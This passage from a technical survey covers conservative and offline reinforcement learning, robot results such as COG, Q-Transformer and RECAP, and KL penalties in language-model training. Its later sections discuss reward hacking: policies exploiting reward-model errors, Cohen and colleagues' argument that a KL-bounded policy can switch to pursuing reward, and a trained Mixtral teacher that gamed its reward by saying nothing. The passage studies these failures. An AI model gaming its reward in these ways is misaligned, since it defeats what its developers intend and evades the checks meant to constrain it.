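- XQCfD combines pre-training and mixed data with a constant pull towards the cloned policy, and showed little or no drop on most tasks.

When Palenicek and colleagues removed the pull, XQCfD forgot everything and failed on six of the 11 tasks. On the other five, cloning had a low success rate and the pull was unnecessary. For example, cloning fitted a square nut only 20–30% of the time, and mixing in demonstrations worked nearly as well as the full method. A constant pull is therefore most useful when the cloned policy is already good. On the task of stacking three blocks, XQCfD was the only method compared that had any success after practice, but it improved on cloning by only about 10%.

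XQCfD also interferes less with exploration because it limits where the pull applies. An ordinary network gives arbitrary actions in states far from the demonstrations, and a pull towards those actions would be harmful. Palenicek and colleagues use a network whose output approaches a uniform distribution in unfamiliar states, so the pull there favours varied actions. This network helped on six tasks, but it also made the actor easier to train, so better exploration may not explain the whole gain.

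The pull toward the data is a Kullback–Leibler penalty, so a rare action needs a higher Q-value than a common one before the agent favours it. If the two actions make up 1% and 99% of the data, the rare action's Q-value must be more than 0.46 higher at a penalty strength of 0.1, but only 0.0046 higher at 0.001. A weak pull therefore lets the agent act on small real improvements, but equally small errors in the critic can make it abandon a good action. In the experiments, weaker pulls caused a larger initial drop in performance and allowed more improvement later.

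A decaying weight should combine the two advantages by starting strong and weakening as the critic improves, but there is little direct evidence for this. Palenicek and colleagues leave adaptive schedules to future work. Goecks and colleagues compared their constant cloning loss with DAPG, which reduces its cloning weight by 1% at each iteration. DAPG learned more slowly on the lander, but it also uses a different kind of reinforcement learning. When rewards are rare, a fixed schedule may weaken the cloning term too early. At 1% per iteration, the weight falls to 37% of its initial value after 100 iterations and to 0.004% after 1,000, whether or not the agent has succeeded. Tying the decay to the agent's success rate would avoid this.

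Mixing old and new data without a term that keeps the policy near the old data suits tasks where early failures do little harm, as in a simulator. RLPD, which takes this approach, had the highest score in five of Kim and Oh's six mazes, but it starts with an untrained policy. Nakamoto and colleagues gave Cal-QL the same network design as RLPD and 20 updates per step. With these changes, Cal-QL's final performance was generally similar to RLPD's or better, with less regret, so offline training is still worthwhile when each failure does serious harm.

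With action chunking, the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before choosing again, so the agent explores with sequences of actions rather than single ones. Suppose the ten rare choices on the fifty-step route all come from one operator in ten, who always chooses correctly. A clone that picks each action separately gets all ten right once in ten billion runs. A clone that copies five actions at a time needs to sample that operator's actions only twice, so it succeeds once in a hundred runs, which is often enough to find a sparse reward. Chunking would not have this advantage if the recorded choices were independent.

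Chunks also carry value back faster. If the critic takes all five actions as input, it can add up five recorded rewards before using an estimate, without the bias towards recorded behaviour that ordinary multi-step backups have. But the agent can't react in the middle of a chunk, and the number of possible chunks grows quickly with their length. With three actions to choose from, there are 243 possible chunks of five, most of which never appear in the data, so the policy still needs a constraint. Palenicek and colleagues note that chunking improves cloning on complex tasks, but that the generative policies it uses are hard to fine-tune with methods like theirs. Those policies also lack the uniform output in unfamiliar states that XQCfD relies on.

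## Use on real robots and in language models

Conservative Q-learning has worked on real robots when the only reward was for success, although the published tests are small. Language-model training uses a term closely related to the behaviour-cloning term, and researchers disagree about how much protection it gives.

### Joining old skills to a new one

*COG* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2020) used CQL to teach a robot arm to take an object out of a closed drawer. In the data for this task, the drawer was already open, and the arm received a reward of 1 for removing the object and 0 otherwise. A second dataset contained other behaviour, such as opening and closing drawers, with every reward set to 0. The arm never opened the drawer and then took the object in a single run. As in the maze, the learner had to carry value back from the runs that removed the object to the runs that opened the drawer.

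In simulation, the policy worked from camera images and the arm's position. These are the success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs:

| Starting condition | Cloning, all data | Cloning, selected successes | CQL, task data only | CQL, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open | 63 | 82 | 98 | 98 |
| Drawer closed | 23 | 27 | 0 | 68 |
| Another drawer blocks the handle | 34 | 35 | 0 | 78 |
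| An object blocks the drawer | 22 | 25 | 0 | 76 |

The third column shows that coverage was essential. The penalty also mattered, because soft actor-critic, which has none, diverged. The environment had no terminal states, so the learner could not learn from the hidden success signal that complicated some of the false-reward experiments. After 500 to 4,000 more episodes of practice, CQL succeeded more than 90% of the time from every new starting condition. Exploration was not an obstacle, because CQL already succeeded often enough before this practice to keep receiving the reward.

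Singh and colleagues spent 20 hours recording drawer movements and 34 hours recording about 4,000 grasps on a real robot arm. The learned policy succeeded in seven of eight trials with the drawer closed, while behaviour cloning on selected successes never succeeded. With only eight trials, the learned policy's true success rate could be anywhere from about 47% to over 99%.

### A floor under the values

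*Q-Transformer* (Chebotar, Vuong and colleagues, 2023) applied conservative learning to a much larger robot dataset. Its network chooses each action one part at a time. With eight parts and ten settings for each, it compares ten options eight times instead of comparing 100 million complete actions.

They also changed the penalty. As in *Actionable Models*, Q-Transformer pulls the values of rare and untried actions towards 0, the lowest possible return, instead of pushing them down without limit. It does so by adding

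(α/2) · E[Q(s, a)², with a from ρ]

where ρ gives each action a probability proportional to 1 − π_β(a|s). In a table, the minimum is

Q(s, a) = y(s, a) · π_β(a|s) / (π_β(a|s) + α · ρ(a|s))

An untried action therefore gets exactly 0, and a rare one keeps a fraction of its value. Suppose again that 79% of the visits to square 3 go north, 20% go east and 1% go south. With α = 1, one update gives:

| Action in square 3 | True value | CQL with uniform μ | Pull towards 0 |
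|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |
| East | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| South | 0.729 | −31.6 | 0.01 |

CQL now ranks the dead end first, and would rank east first only if α were below about 0.72. The pull towards 0 ranks east first at any α, because an action that always fails is already worth 0 and shrinking a positive value cannot take it below 0.

This protection applies only when the choice is between possible success and certain failure, so a rare fast route can still get a lower value than a common slow one. The shrinkage also multiplies along a route. If a route needs ten rare choices, each made 10% of the time in the data, the starting state keeps 42% of its value at α = 0.01 but only 0.2% at α = 0.1, and a network's errors could easily hide a value that small. Q-Transformer counters this by using the recorded return as a minimum for its targets, as Wilcox and colleagues did.

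In a simulated picking task, performance collapsed without the penalty and without the recorded returns. The standard CQL penalty lowered success to about 8%, roughly the share of demonstrations in the data. Chebotar and colleagues suggest that this penalty raised the values of all recorded actions, including those that failed, much as it raises the value of north in the table.

For the main test on real robots, they used 38,000 successful demonstrations of more than 700 tasks and 20,000 failed attempts. They removed the robots' own successes so that Q-Transformer would not see more successes than the cloned policy, RT-1, which learned from the demonstrations alone. The success rates in percent were:

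| Type of task | Tasks | Q-Transformer | Decision Transformer | IQL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place with a drawer | 18 | 64 | 49 | 11 | 17 |
| Open or close a drawer | 7 | 33 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Move an object near a target | 47 | 71 | 40 | 60 | 58 |
| Average of the three types | | 56 | 33 | 27 | 25 |
| Average weighted by tasks | | 66 | 39 | 43 | 42 |

The published averages, 56% for Q-Transformer and 25% for behaviour cloning, give seven drawer tasks as much weight as 47 moving tasks. Weighting by the number of tasks reduces Q-Transformer's lead from 31 points to 24. IQL learned from the same failures as Q-Transformer, so access to failures alone does not explain the lead.

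Trained on about 115,000 successful and 185,000 failed episodes, Q-Transformer reached a success rate of 88% and cloning 82%. Chebotar and colleagues trained each model only once on this dataset, so the six-point lead is uncertain. The smaller gap is expected, since cloning had more good examples to copy.

### Value functions on robots in 2026

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers first train these models by imitation, then often use a value function to improve them. A value function can help link a failure to the earlier mistake that caused it. In an example from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, a robot may fail to insert the filter holder into an espresso machine because it grasped the holder at the wrong angle much earlier.

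The company's method, RECAP, avoids both Q-learning and a conservative penalty. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or failure. They may also take over to correct a mistake.
2. A network learns from complete recorded runs to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, with a label showing whether each one led to more progress than expected. In use, it receives the label for good actions.

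Suppose a good action makes up 10% of the data and is labelled positive 90% of the time, while a bad action makes up the other 90% and is labelled positive 5% of the time. A policy conditioned on the positive label then chooses the good action 67% of the time. Conditioning on the label in this way is a form of one-step reinforcement learning, repeated each time the robot collects new data. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-function could in principle do better, but they found their estimator simple and highly reliable. RECAP more than doubled the rate of completed work on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved failures, though human corrections as well as the reward contributed to these gains.

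Several systems from 2026 extend this work:

- *RL Token* (2026) trains an actor and a critic during online practice, on top of a pretrained model. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the motivation is precision, such as aligning a screwdriver with a tiny screw.
- *RynnValue* (2026) uses a learned estimate of the time left until success. On four real tasks, offline reinforcement learning with this estimate succeeded 82.5% of the time, compared with 23.8% for imitation. In online training, it reached 72.5%, compared with 48.8% for a sparse reward.
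- *WCM* (2026) trains a different critic and reports better results than RECAP or weighted cloning on seven real tasks, after eight rounds of 50 attempts per task.
- *OVOGO* (2026) trains offline on 100 recorded attempts at stacking blocks. It succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 13 for RECAP, 11 for further imitation and 9 for the original model.

The *RynnValue* comparison suggests that sparse rewards still hurt performance, and that a learned measure of progress can reduce the harm. *OVOGO*'s lead over RECAP is only three trials, which could easily be chance.

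Reports like these show that a method can work on a particular robot, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would work elsewhere, because developers choose the tasks, tune their own method and have little reason to publish failures. New systems also tend to change the critic, the policy and the data together, so it is seldom clear which change led to a higher score.

### The KL penalty in language models

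A language model can be treated as a policy whose state is the prompt and whose action is the response. In the usual training from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to maximise

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the predicted reward and π_ref is the starting model, also called the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new model's responses. The reward model has learned from a limited set of responses, and its errors elsewhere resemble overestimated Q-values for unsupported actions.

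The KL penalty thus keeps the new policy close to existing behaviour, as a behaviour-cloning term does. A cloning loss averages over recorded actions, so it penalises a policy for dropping them, whereas the KL penalty averages over the new policy's own responses and so penalises those that the reference model rarely gives. As with KL penalties in offline reinforcement learning, the best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the reference model as prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

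CQL's penalty in a table is a chi-squared divergence, which treats rare outputs very differently. Suppose there are only two possible responses, and training raises the rarer one to 50%:

| Original probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 1.6 | 24 |
| 0.01% | 3.9 | 2,499 |
| 0.0001% | 6.2 | 249,999 |

Between the second row and the last, the response becomes 10,000 times rarer. The KL divergence grows less than fourfold, while the chi-squared divergence grows about 10,000-fold.

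*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward. If rewards range from 0 to R and β is the penalty's weight, the best KL-penalised policy can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β). Adding a chi-squared penalty lowers that limit to about 1 + R/β. For example, a reward model might wrongly score a bad response at 1 and every other response at 0. If the bad response starts with a probability of 0.01% and β = 0.1, its probability can rise to 69% under the KL penalty, but only to about 0.09% under the combined penalty.

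Their method, χPO, modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces the logarithm of π/π_ref in DPO's loss with that logarithm plus the ratio itself. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is enough for χPO. They then trained a model with a billion parameters to summarise posts, and GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline. The win rates in percent were:

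| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO was much more robust to a weak penalty and to long training. At DPO's standard setting, in the first row, there was no significant difference. The same β also gives χPO a stronger penalty, because it adds the chi-squared term to the KL term. The experiment therefore supports χPO as easier to tune, but not as clearly better when both methods are well tuned.

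The chi-squared penalty also restricts rare responses that are good. If a policy makes each of 500 words 2% more likely, the whole response becomes about 20,000 times more likely. KL depends on the logarithm of that ratio, which is only 9.9, so it penalises such gradual improvement far less.

Whether a KL penalty is enough may depend on how large the reward errors can be. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can work well if extreme errors are sufficiently rare (light-tailed). With heavy-tailed error, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the starting model. Giving a one-in-a-billion response a 1% chance adds only about 0.15 to the KL divergence, so an error of several thousand in that response's reward would easily outweigh the penalty. The reward models they measured were consistent with light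 tails, which is the best evidence against the strongest warnings about KL penalties, at least for models of that kind.

Another remedy penalises unusual situations as well as unusual actions. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies a chi-squared penalty to the states and actions a policy visits, and proves that this can guarantee improvement in the true reward. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on that work, the penalty must be larger when the flawed reward correlates less with the true one. In experiments with flawed rewards, the chi-squared penalty often worked better than a KL penalty and was less sensitive to its weight.

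### Staying close to an imitator

A reference model only imitates people, so a policy can stay close to the model without staying close to the people, as *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows. Suppose a person never takes some action, but an uncertain imitator gives it a 1% chance. A policy identical to the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and infinity from the person.

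Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to shorter programs. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the person's behaviour so far. Another program makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then switches to pursuing the reward.
2. If describing the event and the switch takes Δ extra bits, the second program has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
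3. Before the event, the data cannot tell the two programs apart, so the imitator must keep giving the second one some weight.
4. A policy that makes the switch therefore has a KL divergence of at most Δ bits from the imitator, however long it goes on acting.

If Δ is 100, a lifetime KL limit of 100 bits would not rule out nearly maximal pursuit of the reward, even if no person would ever behave that way. More data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened remain possible.

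Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument by training the language model Mixtral to act as a teacher, with a reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Within a total KL budget of 20 nats (about 29 bits), the teacher learned to say nothing, so the student's replies were empty and received a neutral score. GPT-3.5 preferred the original teacher to the trained one in 89% of comparisons, and in 85% when the budget was 10 nats.

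The experiment shows that a policy can incur a KL penalty once and then behave strangely with little further penalty. It does not show a capable agent escaping control, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their ideal imitator is unrealistic. The proof is also of little use for chi-squared penalties, because the same argument can only show that they stay below about 2^Δ. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the person, and asks for help when those models disagree. Nobody yet knows how to compute this efficiently for a large language model.

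### Can sparse rewards take a model beyond its starting point?

Developers also train language models on mathematics and programming with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether this teaches new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their starting models when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had many. For example, suppose a starting model has a 1% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while its trained version always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With 500 attempts per problem, the starting model solves about 99% of them. However, some of the problems solved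 over many attempts may be lucky guesses, so this measure can overstate the starting model's reasoning ability.

The best evidence on the other side comes from longer training in *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on varied tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed on every attempt. Training used a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a more recent version of the policy, so the penalty did not keep the model close to its starting point throughout training.

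The KL formula allows large gains even without such replacements. At β = 0.1, it can raise the probability of a correct answer from 0.01% to 69%, the same increase as for a wrong answer rewarded by mistake. Exploration is the harder problem, because 16 attempts have only a 0.16% chance of producing that correct answer. Success after repeated failure doesn't settle the dispute either, because a model with a 0.3% success rate could still fail 1,000 times in a row.
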